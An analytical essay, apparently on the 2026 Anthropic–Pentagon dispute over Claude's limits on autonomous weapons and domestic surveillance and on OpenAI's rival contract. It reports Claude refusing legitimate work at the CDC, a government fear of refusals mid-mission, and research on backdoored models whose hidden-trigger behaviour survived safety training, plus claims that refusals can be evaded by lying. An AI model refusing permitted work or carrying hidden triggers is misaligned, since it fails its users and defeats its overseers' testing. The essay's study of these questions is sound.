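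Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons is also about reliability, but he worries that the model will fire at the wrong thing, while Michael worries that it will refuse to fire. In a January email to the Department, Amodei wrote that his proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing the Department's expertise in running operations.

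Michael's fear that Claude would refuse a request mid-mission also has little to do with the disputed clause. Anthropic's two limits were contract terms with no technical enforcement, so they could not make Claude stop working. Refusals come from training, which deleting a line from the usage policy would not change. If Claude refuses legitimate military requests, the Pentagon needs Anthropic to retrain it and needs to test the result.

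In other interviews, Michael claimed more broadly that Anthropic's values could spoil whatever Claude helps to build. He told CNBC in March that policy preferences "baked into the model" could leave troops with ineffective weapons and body armor, according to Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt's Decision to Label Anthropic as 'Supply Chain Risk'*. Semafor quoted him as saying that he did not want Lockheed Martin using Claude to design weapons for him, but if Boeing wanted to use it for commercial jets, "have at it". His position was much narrower than that of Hegseth, who had announced a week earlier that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic.

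### The memorandum of 2 March

Michael set out the official case on 2 March in a four-page memorandum, which Hegseth relied on when he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk the next day. Michael argued on technical grounds that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. He wrote that Claude might also "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data. In his view, the Department would be running a "black box" controlled by a hostile company, perhaps with hidden biases or backdoors. On the March podcast, he added that a rogue developer could "poison the model", according to Fortune (2026).

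The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that Anthropic answered with evidence the government did not rebut. Once Anthropic hands the model to the Department or a contractor, the company cannot open, alter or shut down the model, or read what users type into it. A deployed model does not change by itself. To update Claude, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Department and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it in operations.

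By the summer the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that Anthropic might secretly build its "moral and policy judgments" into a model before delivering it. Justice Department lawyers told Judge Lin in July that models are so "staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them as it would hardware, according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

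This argument is harder to dismiss, because tests can miss behavior that appears only in unusual conditions. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave when they saw a hidden trigger, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. But any supplier could build in such a trigger, including one that had signed an "any lawful use" clause. If the Pentagon is worried about secret tampering, better testing and a second supplier would help more than new contract language.

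The rest of the memorandum described how, in Michael's view, a "potentially manageable" business negotiation had become an unacceptable threat. According to the memorandum, Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", used the talks for its own public relations, and become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and its leaders had finally questioned a use of Claude during active military operations. Judge Lin ruled that these reasons did not justify the Section 3252 designation, though the D.C. Circuit later upheld the one under Section 4713.

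The "approval role" was a real-time telephone call that, by Michael's account, Anthropic wanted before it would allow an exception to a red line. Anthropic's general answer is that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic has never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". If Michael's account is right, the call would have given the military more room by allowing exceptions to an otherwise absolute ban. It would still have been a bad procedure, because nobody with 90 seconds to stop a missile can telephone a supplier. The two sides would have done better to write down the exceptions in advance. But Anthropic could not see or block what the military did with Claude, so a commander who skipped the call would have breached a contract but could still have used the system.

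The complaint about a military operation referred to the Anthropic executive's question to a software supplier, apparently about the Maduro raid. In his memorandum, Michael described the use as "clearly permitted" under the existing terms. He did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it, and Amodei had already said the company did not object. One question of unknown purpose is weak evidence that Anthropic wanted control over operations. Still, officers planning a secret raid would understandably dislike questions from a supplier, and Michael could reasonably wonder whether a question might one day be followed by a refusal.

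Government lawyers also referred repeatedly to Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This is the best evidence for Michael's argument about reliability, since the refusals actually hindered an agency's work, and a unit under attack can't wait for a fix as a health agency usually can. During the talks, Anthropic told the Department that the problem, which arose on its commercial model, was "almost resolved". The episode shows that a government user needs a version of the model suited to its work, which is why Anthropic makes Claude Gov, but it has no bearing on the two limits that Anthropic refused to drop.

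### Battlefield management and weapons development

Michael gave a different explanation for the designation in November, when he complained to CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. He argued that the Department's suppliers develop weapons, so a model they cannot use for that work puts the supply chain at risk, according to extracts that Freedom Bunker published.

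Michael was right about the published terms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits developing or designing weapons, and it prohibits targeting or tracking people without their consent, including for battlefield management. The current version took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, but an earlier Anthropic policy also contained the ban on battlefield management.

These are Anthropic's default rules for all its customers, however, and the policy allows the company to negotiate different restrictions with governments. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), dated 16 March, gave the analysis of foreign intelligence as an example of what it might allow. The same page said that its bans on designing or using weapons would remain, which seems to support Michael. But Anthropic had offered the Pentagon much more than that page suggests:

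| Use | Published rules for all customers | What Anthropic still refused in the Pentagon talks |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons development | Prohibited | No general ban |
| Battlefield management | Prohibited | No general ban |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The Pentagon and Anthropic never signed a deal, so those concessions never took effect. A defence contractor that buys the ordinary version of Claude today and uses it to design a missile would break the rules, as Michael said. But the clause the Pentagon demanded would have covered its contractors and subcontractors, and by the end of the talks Anthropic objected to only two uses. Michael's complaint therefore describes the current terms accurately but is misleading about why the negotiations failed.

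### Refusal, veto and compulsion

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly objected to "a private veto over lawful operations". A veto stops a decision from taking effect, but a supplier's refusal does that only if the government cannot get what it needs elsewhere.

For a while Anthropic came fairly close to having a veto. The military was using Claude in the war with Iran, and Trump gave the Pentagon six months to replace it. But Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move to another supplier. Michael said that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had left Anthropic by September (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*), and in October he ruled out Anthropic's return (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls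 can keep AI labs in line*). So the Pentagon had to spend time and effort working around the refusal, but the refusal did not prevent it from doing anything for long. "Veto" would be a fairer word if one company were far ahead of the rest, or if every capable supplier refused the same use.

Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and "decline its business". He objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems and still controls how the military uses them. He would have a good case against a supplier that waited until the military depended on it and then announced new restrictions, but Anthropic's two limits had been in its Pentagon policy from the start. The Department gave the company a security clearance and a contract while those limits were in force, and it was later the one to ask for new terms. Depending on one supplier is still dangerous, but the Pentagon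 can reduce the danger by keeping a second supplier ready and requiring long notice before either side leaves.

Hardly anyone disputes that the Pentagon may choose a different supplier. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could decline to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The argument from democratic authority, that elected officials should not have to accept a company's conditions, fully supports that choice.

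This view gives much less support to Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act. Under that law, the president can make companies put contracts needed for national defence ahead of other work, and the government used it to increase vaccine and ventilator production during the COVID-19 pandemic. Congress passed the Act, so using it for those purposes is consistent with Michael's idea of who makes the rules. But making a company fill an order sooner is different from making it supply a product for a use it considers unsafe. Fortune noted that compelling a company to produce something comes closer to nationalizing it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, told the magazine that forcing companies to allow battlefield uses they call unreliable would set "a very dangerous precedent".

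Michael's principle also counts against the threat. He said no company should impose policies beyond what Congress has passed, but Congress has not passed a law requiring AI companies to sell their models for every lawful military use. That requirement comes from Hegseth's January memorandum, in which he told Pentagon officials what to put in their contracts but left companies free not to sign them.

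## The view that a supplier may keep a few fixed limits

Anthropic agrees that the government decides what the military does. It claims only that a supplier may refuse in advance to provide its product for a few named uses, provided the customer can buy from someone else. Anthropic's lawyers wrote in the *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that if the two sides cannot agree on how to work together, "then they should not work together".

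The company defends its two remaining limits with different arguments. Its argument for the limit on weapons is mostly about what current models can do, while its argument for the limit on surveillance is about what a democracy should be allowed to do to its own people.

### Weapons and the reliability of current models

In his statement of 26 February, Amodei argued against supplying fully autonomous weapons in three steps:

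1. Today's frontier models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets by themselves.
2. A weapon that depends on an unreliable model endangers American troops and civilians.
3. Anthropic will not knowingly supply a product that does this.

He added that trained troops exercise a critical judgment that nobody can expect from these weapons without proper oversight.

The government has hardly contested the first step. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed as undisputed facts that language models can produce answers that diverge from their developers' goals, and that the risk grows when a model acts with little or no supervision. Michael gave his warning about manipulation as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but it is also a good reason not to let any company's model fire weapons on its own.

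There is less evidence from military settings. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, published the results of 21 simulated nuclear crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival states. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. That is alarming, but Payne was testing strategy, not whether a model can distinguish a tank from a bus. The models also played only one another, so we cannot compare them with human players, and their developers have since released newer models.

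Few public figures exist on target recognition, and some of them are older and concern a different kind of AI. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Project Maven's image-recognition software was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Amodei's first premise is therefore probably right, but the public evidence for it is indirect.

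Someone could accept that premise and still think the Pentagon, rather than Anthropic, should act on it. The Pentagon's directive already requires realistic testing, and a weapon that attacks the wrong things should fail those tests. Anthropic's ban adds protection only if the tests are poor, if officials cut them short, or if the developer knows of failures that the testers would miss. Amodei relies on the last possibility in his emails. It is plausible, though the Pentagon knows far more than Anthropic about what happens to equipment in combat.

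"Reliable enough" also needs a standard. Soldiers misidentify targets too, and a model that did so less often would save lives. Amodei did not say what error rate would satisfy him or who would measure it. Without an answer, a limit he presents as temporary could last as long as the company wanted.

### Surveillance and the purpose of the law

Agencies can buy records about people without a warrant, and AI can combine those records into a picture of someone's life. Amodei concluded from this that using AI for mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, and that where it is legal, the law has not caught up with the technology. He told the Pentagon the same thing privately, writing in an email that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

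The factual steps in this argument are strong, but the conclusion is harder to establish, because someone could accept every fact and still think that catching spies or terrorists justifies the intrusion. Congress has also passed up chances to ban these purchases. Amodei treats this as delay, but a Pentagon lawyer could see a decision not to ban them. The Supreme Court's ruling on phone location records gives Amodei some support, since the justices thought an old rule did not fit a much more revealing technology.

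If next year's model made no mistakes, most of the objection to autonomous weapons would disappear, because a weapon would attack only what its commander intended. But the objection to surveillance would become stronger, because the government would have a more accurate picture of each person's life.

The two arguments overlap a little. In the talks, Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a worry about reliability. And Amodei's worry about weapons is partly political. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he named four tools that autocrats could use to oppress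 people: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalized propaganda and AI strategic advisers.

In the essay, Amodei took a firmer line on domestic surveillance than on autonomous weapons, which he thought could have legitimate uses in defending a democracy. But he also feared that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, but a perfectly reliable drone would obey, so improving the models would not address this fear. If Anthropic still holds this view, it would need to see controls on who commands such weapons, as well as good test results, before it dropped the limit.

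### What Anthropic offered alongside its refusal

Anthropic kept a few fixed limits but made concessions to the Pentagon. It dropped most of its other restrictions and proposed joint research to make the models more reliable. It also promised to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and to keep Claude available in the meantime "for as long as required". O'Brien (2026), in *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands*, reported that the company was not walking away from the talks. After the designation, Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, until the move was complete.

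The promise to help with the move is a good answer to Hegseth's complaint that Big Tech was holding troops "hostage", because a supplier that wanted to exploit the military's dependence would make leaving difficult. But the answer is incomplete. Anthropic offered to continue on its proposed terms, which included the two limits, so the Pentagon would have had to fight a war under conditions it had rejected.

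The research offer might have produced the standard that Amodei's argument lacks, since the two sides could have agreed on tests and a passing score. The offer also shows that Anthropic does not oppose autonomous weapons on principle. Anyone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill a person should be troubled by it, because Anthropic was volunteering to help make such machines work.

Michael was not interested in this kind of compromise. In January he called Anthropic's guardrails "just not workable", according to emails made public on 30 June (Dellinger, 2026, *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic*). Amodei seems to have tried to separate defensive weapons from offensive ones, which might have settled the issue of missile defence, but Michael replied that "there is no distinction in our world". His answer is surprising, because the directive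 has looser rules for defending bases and ships. The day before Hegseth announced the designation, Amodei was still objecting that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

Yet the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied in February that it wanted either of the disputed uses. He said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If he was right, the limits would have barely constrained the Pentagon unless its plans changed. A supplier might still want them in case that happened, since a spokesman's assurance does not bind his successors.

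### Whether refusing to sell amounts to making policy

Michael accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control the U.S military", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). He also described Claude's constitution as an attempt to impose corporate laws on Americans. This is the harshest form of the accountability objection, and Anthropic has two replies to it.

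Hegseth has charged that such limits give the supplier a veto. One reply is that the government can still carry out its policy with another company's model, as long as good alternatives exist.

The other argument is that limits fixed in advance leave commanders free to run their operations. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. A commander who knows that Claude is unavailable for two kinds of work can plan around this. A supplier that judged each mission as it came up would be taking part in military decisions.

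A disputed conversation about missiles bears on this second reply. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that in early December Michael asked Amodei about hypersonic missiles heading for the United States and was outraged by Amodei's answer. In the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a defence official described a similar exchange about a nuclear missile at a January meeting, and said Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call the company. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had never asked for an approval role.

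Both accounts reflect the Pentagon's side, and they disagree about the month and the missile. But if Amodei did say this, he undermined his best argument. A limit that Anthropic could lift over the phone is not really fixed, and the company would still have to judge individual operations.

The appeals court raised a further difficulty. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. A customer that signs a contract with two written limits will want to know that the next version of the model won't have more. Anthropic could address this by promising to disclose any trained refusal that affects military work and letting the Pentagon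 test for such refusals.

### Why only these two uses

Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that contract records *The Intercept* sued for show a close relationship between the military and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. A critic may fairly ask why a company so involved in military work refuses exactly two uses.

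There is a decent case for treating intelligence analysis differently from autonomous weapons, because an analyst can check Claude's summary against the original reports before anyone acts on it, while nobody can undo a missile strike. The case is weaker for cyber operations. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malicious software aimed mainly at Ukraine. It spread around the world, disrupted shipping and hospitals, and caused damage that the White House put at $10 billion. If an unreliable model is too dangerous to fire a missile on its own, it may also be too dangerous to launch a cyberattack on its own. Anthropic's two limits would forbid this only if the attack counted as lethal autonomous warfare.

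Amodei's essay raises a similar problem. The limits Anthropic insisted on in the talks don't cover two of the four tools he worried about: personalized propaganda and strategic advisers. Propaganda aimed at a government's own citizens seems at least as bad for a democracy as surveillance of them. Payne's war games, the most striking recent evidence that language models show bad military judgment, tested something close to strategic advice. Anthropic permits operational planning and simulation, presumably because a human can reject the advice.

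The surveillance limit also protects only Americans or people in the United States. Anthropic called mass domestic surveillance of Americans a violation of fundamental rights, but foreigners have those rights too. The principle in Amodei's essay explains the limit better. A government that can watch all its own citizens can find and intimidate its opponents, which makes it more like an autocracy. Spying on another country's army does not have this effect.

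So the list looks like the part of a longer list that Anthropic would not bargain away, rather than a pure deduction from its principles. That is a reasonable way to negotiate, and a customer can follow two limits more easily than twenty. But it means Anthropic cannot treat everything outside the list as safe.

### Principle or publicity

In his March memorandum, Michael accused Anthropic of using the talks for its own public relations, and the company did argue its case in public. Amodei published his essay in January and discussed the same subject with the *New York Times* on 12 February, during the talks. In an internal memorandum that *The Information* later published, he dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" and praised Anthropic for holding to its red lines with integrity. A company whose reputation depends on safety could gain from such a dispute, whatever the effect on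 its government sales.

Amodei defended the same two limits in emails he had no reason to expect the public to read, which counts against the idea that publicity was the main motive. The limits had also been in Anthropic's Pentagon policy for more than a year before the dispute. Pentagon officials were talking to reporters too, and Amodei complained about it in the emails. Michael had a possible motive of his own, since he held stock in xAI, an Anthropic competitor, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026).

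None of this proves that either man was insincere. Motives help predict whether Anthropic will keep its limits when doing so becomes unpopular, but they are not evidence of whether a model can safely choose targets.

### What "mass" and "fully autonomous" leave open

Amodei's statement does not specify the number of people, type of record or length of time that turns ordinary surveillance into mass surveillance. The basic phrase also varies between "mass domestic surveillance", which could include a foreign student in Ohio but not an American living in Paris, and "mass surveillance of Americans", which could include the American but not the student.

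Suppose an agency buys location records for a million phones and asks Claude which owners regularly visit a foreign embassy. This is counterintelligence, which Amodei supports when it is lawful. But it also requires Claude to examine the movements of a million people, most of them Americans whom nobody suspects of anything. A lawyer on either side would find it hard to tell from the published wording whether Anthropic forbids this.

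Vague words are common in law, and courts have interpreted the ban on "unreasonable" searches for more than two centuries. But courts hear both sides and publish their reasons. In a secret military program, the customer will usually interpret the contract alone. If it asks the supplier instead, it invites the complaint that a company is approving operations. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation. A clearer contract might have prevented that dispute.

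### A target approved in seconds

The weapons limit is hardest to apply when a human takes part but has little time to think. For example, Claude might study drone footage and intelligence reports and propose targets, and an operator might approve or reject each one within seconds.

The D.C. Circuit described how Claude could carry out an attack alone by identifying an object as a military target, determining that the criteria for attacking were satisfied, and launching the strike. In the imagined system, Claude does the first two steps, but the operator controls the launch. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", so the limit on them does not cover this system, which keeps the operator in the loop. Anthropic's general ban on battlefield management would not have applied either, because the company had offered to drop it for the Pentagon.

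Something like this may already have happened with other software. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person a system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts had to verify targets independently.

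A simple calculation shows why the time matters. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are mistakes. Suppose also that an operator catches 20% of the mistakes in a 20-second review and 80% in a 10-minute review. These catch rates are invented for illustration:

| Human review of each target | Total review time | Mistaken strikes | Does Anthropic's limit forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
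| None | 0 hours | 100 | Yes |
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 80 | No |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 20 | No |

On these numbers, most of the safety comes from giving the operator more time, which Anthropic's limit does not require. The reliability argument applies almost as strongly to the 20-second review as to no review. Anthropic could reply that even a hurried operator can refuse an order and be held responsible in court. That benefit is real and fits Amodei's fear of an army that needs no one's cooperation, but it is different from the accuracy he emphasized in February.

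Small changes to the design make the case even harder. The operator might approve 50 targets with one click, or the system might fire unless the operator objected within ten seconds. The Pentagon's directive would count the second design as an autonomous weapon, because it can engage targets without further human action. Amodei's wording could support either answer, because the weapon can attack without anyone deciding that it should, but a human is still watching, so it does not remove humans "entirely".

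A contract could settle these cases by requiring a separate human decision for each attack, a minimum review time, and access to the evidence behind each proposed target. It would need an exception for missile defence, where ten minutes is far too long for a review. The Senate's draft defence bill would require that operators be able to intervene, but its main published terms include no minimum time for doing so.

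## The view that companies should accept lawful use and protect limits by other means

OpenAI shares many of Anthropic's worries but largely agrees with the Pentagon about who should decide. In February 2026 it accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and tried to protect its three red lines through software, its own staff and contract terms based on existing law. It published several clauses of the agreement on 28 February and two more on 2 March. Neither side has released the whole contract, so outsiders can judge the approach only from extracts.

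### Why OpenAI signed

OpenAI argued in principles published in July that democracies need access to powerful AI both to defend themselves and to govern the technology well. It said hard choices about force and privacy belong to governments that answer to their people and follow the law. Altman told an investor conference in March that it is "bad for society" when companies abandon the democratic process, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Takes Jab At Anthropic, Says 'It’s Bad For Society'* (2026).

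Altman's argument resembles Michael's, but he does not apply it in every case. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reported that he also pledged that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution". So Altman, like Amodei, would refuse something that elected officials had approved, and the two disagree mostly about method.

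OpenAI also believes that a company gains influence by staying involved, and some evidence supports this. Before its deal with the Pentagon, OpenAI wanted researchers with security clearances to track how the military used its models, and wanted to keep the models in the cloud and off devices such as drones. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) suggested these proposals might meet the same resistance as Anthropic's, but OpenAI says it got both. Three days after the deal, Altman won a clause on bought data. The Pentagon had refused Anthropic's request to ban bulk collection of Americans' public information, according to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026).

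However, OpenAI was negotiating at an unusually good time, because the Pentagon had just expelled a supplier it depended on. OpenAI had less success when it asked the government to offer every developer the same terms and not to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hegseth signed the designations anyway, and Google later accepted terms that look weaker than OpenAI's.

OpenAI's third argument is that several layers of protection are better than one prohibition. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national-security partnerships, complained that critics talked as if one line in a usage policy alone protected Americans from mass surveillance. Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, quotes her as saying that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses anyway". This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's purely written limits, but it helps OpenAI only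 if its own controls work inside a classified network.

Mulligan also said the Department had not asked OpenAI to change how its models behave. But The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) found a clause in contract papers released in September, in an update to OpenAI's 2025 contract, that called for special models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the Department proposed this wording in a draft and OpenAI rejected it. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then took this back. The Pentagon says the phrase is in no active contract with OpenAI. The 27 February agreement has a section with the same heading as the clause, but the government blacked out the text.

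If OpenAI's account is right, the Department did try to change how the models behave, and OpenAI talked it out of doing so. That supports the case for staying involved, but it does not fit well with Mulligan's description of what the Department wanted.

### The clauses published in February

The agreement begins by allowing "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational needs and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI has not said which protocols these are. The other published clauses appear to narrow this permission.

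The Department may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* pointed out that the Pentagon's directive does not require a person to approve each use of force. If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not restrict it. The ban on other high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those that existing rules already reserve for a human.

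The surveillance terms require any handling of "private information" to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The Department may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of US persons (mainly citizens and permanent residents). Another clause bars using it for domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act, an 1878 law limiting the use of troops as police, and other laws permit it.

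The digital-rights group EFF asked what "unconstrained" means and who decides. The question matters because a search limited to one city, one month or one written purpose is arguably constrained. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said such wording was not a complete prohibition and left the company's leaders with options.

The word "private" caused a more immediate problem, because a Pentagon lawyer could argue that records anyone can buy are not private. When someone on X asked Mulligan whether the Pentagon could analyse commercially available data on a large scale, she replied that it "has no legal authority to do this". In response, The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) cited a declassified 2022 intelligence report that describes the government, including the Pentagon, collecting such data. This is a serious mistake for a company that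 relies on existing law to protect its limits.

### The additions of 2 March

After heavy criticism, Altman asked Michael to rework the agreement, and they added two sentences. Under the first, "consistent with applicable laws", the system shall not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Department accepts that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of these people, including through buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that the earlier text would have left location, browsing and financial records from data brokers "up for grabs".

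The new text was an improvement because it explicitly mentions purchased data and does not depend on the word "unconstrained". It also omits the word "mass", so it can protect individuals as well as large groups.

The opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws," may weaken the ban. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) argues that it could either reinforce the ban or make it conditional on those laws. Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the rest of the agreement points to a condition, with the Pentagon deciding what the laws mean. On that reading, the ban might cover only surveillance that was already illegal. But the second sentence mentions buying data, which the government considers legal. Mentioning it would have little purpose if every legal purchase were still allowed, so the stricter reading seems more plausible.

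OpenAI also said the Department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the system without a new agreement. This promise is not in either of the two published sentences, and Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel, told The Intercept that he did not believe it was in the contract. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) considers the exclusion of intelligence agencies meaningful because they buy so much data. But he asks whether their staff could use the system in a joint task force, or get another part of the Pentagon to run a search for them. The exclusion may also be temporary, since Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

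### Two searches of bought location data

Suppose an analyst at a military command that isn't one of the excluded agencies has phone locations from a data broker. She asks an OpenAI model to trace a named American's movements over the past month because he has met a foreign official.

Under the February text, she could probably do this. The Department could argue that the bought records were not private information, and that following one man for a stated foreign intelligence purpose was not unconstrained monitoring. The March additions seem to forbid it, since she is deliberately tracking an American with commercially acquired data. The Department's one remaining argument would be that searching data it already holds is not "surveillance", because, as Laperruque explains, the government has long counted only the collection of data as surveillance. But the new text also prohibits "tracking"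 and the "use" of bought data, which makes this argument much weaker.

The additions, read literally, are stricter here than Anthropic's limit, which concerned mass surveillance and would not clearly protect a single suspect. They might even block a legitimate counterintelligence inquiry, so the Pentagon may not read them that literally.

Suppose the analyst asks the model to search two million phones for any that regularly visit a foreign military base. She is looking for foreign agents, but many of the phones belong to Americans, and the model examines their movements too. The February text would probably allow this search because the search is limited and has a foreign purpose. The additions probably allow it as well, because she does not intend to watch Americans.

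| Use of the model | February text | With the March additions |
|---|---|---|
| Track a named American | Probably allowed | Prohibited on a plain reading |
| Search bulk data that includes Americans | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Look up one American found in that search | Probably allowed | Prohibited, unless the Department treats searches of stored data as exempt |

To show how many people an incidental search can affect, Laperruque cites US Special Operations Command's purchase of location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of those users were American, the military obtained the locations of 980,000 Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking anyone. Tillipman suggests either defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results or writing rules for handling those results.

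The bulk search is also much closer to what Anthropic feared. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that Amodei told his staff the Pentagon had offered, near the end of the talks, to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". If he was right, this may explain why the Pentagon could accept OpenAI's wording. OpenAI's additions restrict the deliberate tracking of Americans but leave a good deal of room for bulk analysis.

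### Whether the contract freezes present law

OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the limits would still apply if the government later loosened its rules. This matters most for the weapons directive, which Hegseth can change without asking Congress.

The published clauses only partly support it. They cite the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but only in a sentence about testing weapons. The sentence on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date, so most readers would take it to mean whatever rules apply at the time. The surveillance clauses mention the "FISA Act of 1978", but 1978 is the year Congress passed the act, and nobody thinks the contract revives the original text, which did not yet contain Section 702.

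So if Hegseth weakened the directive, the contract might keep the old testing requirements, but its limit on autonomous weapons might loosen along with Pentagon policy. An unpublished clause may prevent this. Tillipman says the public cannot judge how the freeze works without the full agreement. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI could clear up the doubts only by releasing it.

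Even a perfect freeze on the rules would let the Pentagon reinterpret them. Laperruque recalls secret Justice Department memos from 2001 that approved dragnet surveillance of Americans. Officials treated the memos as law for years before the department withdrew them as unsound. A freeze would also preserve the current gaps in the rules on purchased data and human judgment.

### "Safety theater" and OpenAI's reply

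In the same message to staff, Amodei estimated that safeguards like OpenAI's were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He argued that a model cannot detect whether a human will check its work or whether its data is about Americans, and that users can often get around a refusal by lying. He also called Altman's public statements "straight up lies". He apologized after the message leaked, according to Fortune (2026).

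Amodei was writing about a competitor that had just replaced his company, and his percentages were only his impression. But OpenAI had also made premature claims. On 28 February it said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work. Four days later Connie LaRossa, its policy lead for national security, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". The two sides had given themselves three months to settle the technical details.

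Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works for OpenAI, told critics that the company meant what it said and was "not looking for loopholes", but admitted that much would depend on the details. Mulligan argued that people who distrust the government to interpret OpenAI's contract have no reason to think Anthropic's restrictions would have held either. The Decoder answered that Anthropic wanted explicit bans because they leave less to interpret.

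Each side has a point about a different danger. An explicit ban makes it harder for an honest Pentagon lawyer to approve the disputed use, but it does little to stop an official willing to break the contract in secret. OpenAI's monitoring, if it works, could do more to stop such an official than Anthropic's written limits.

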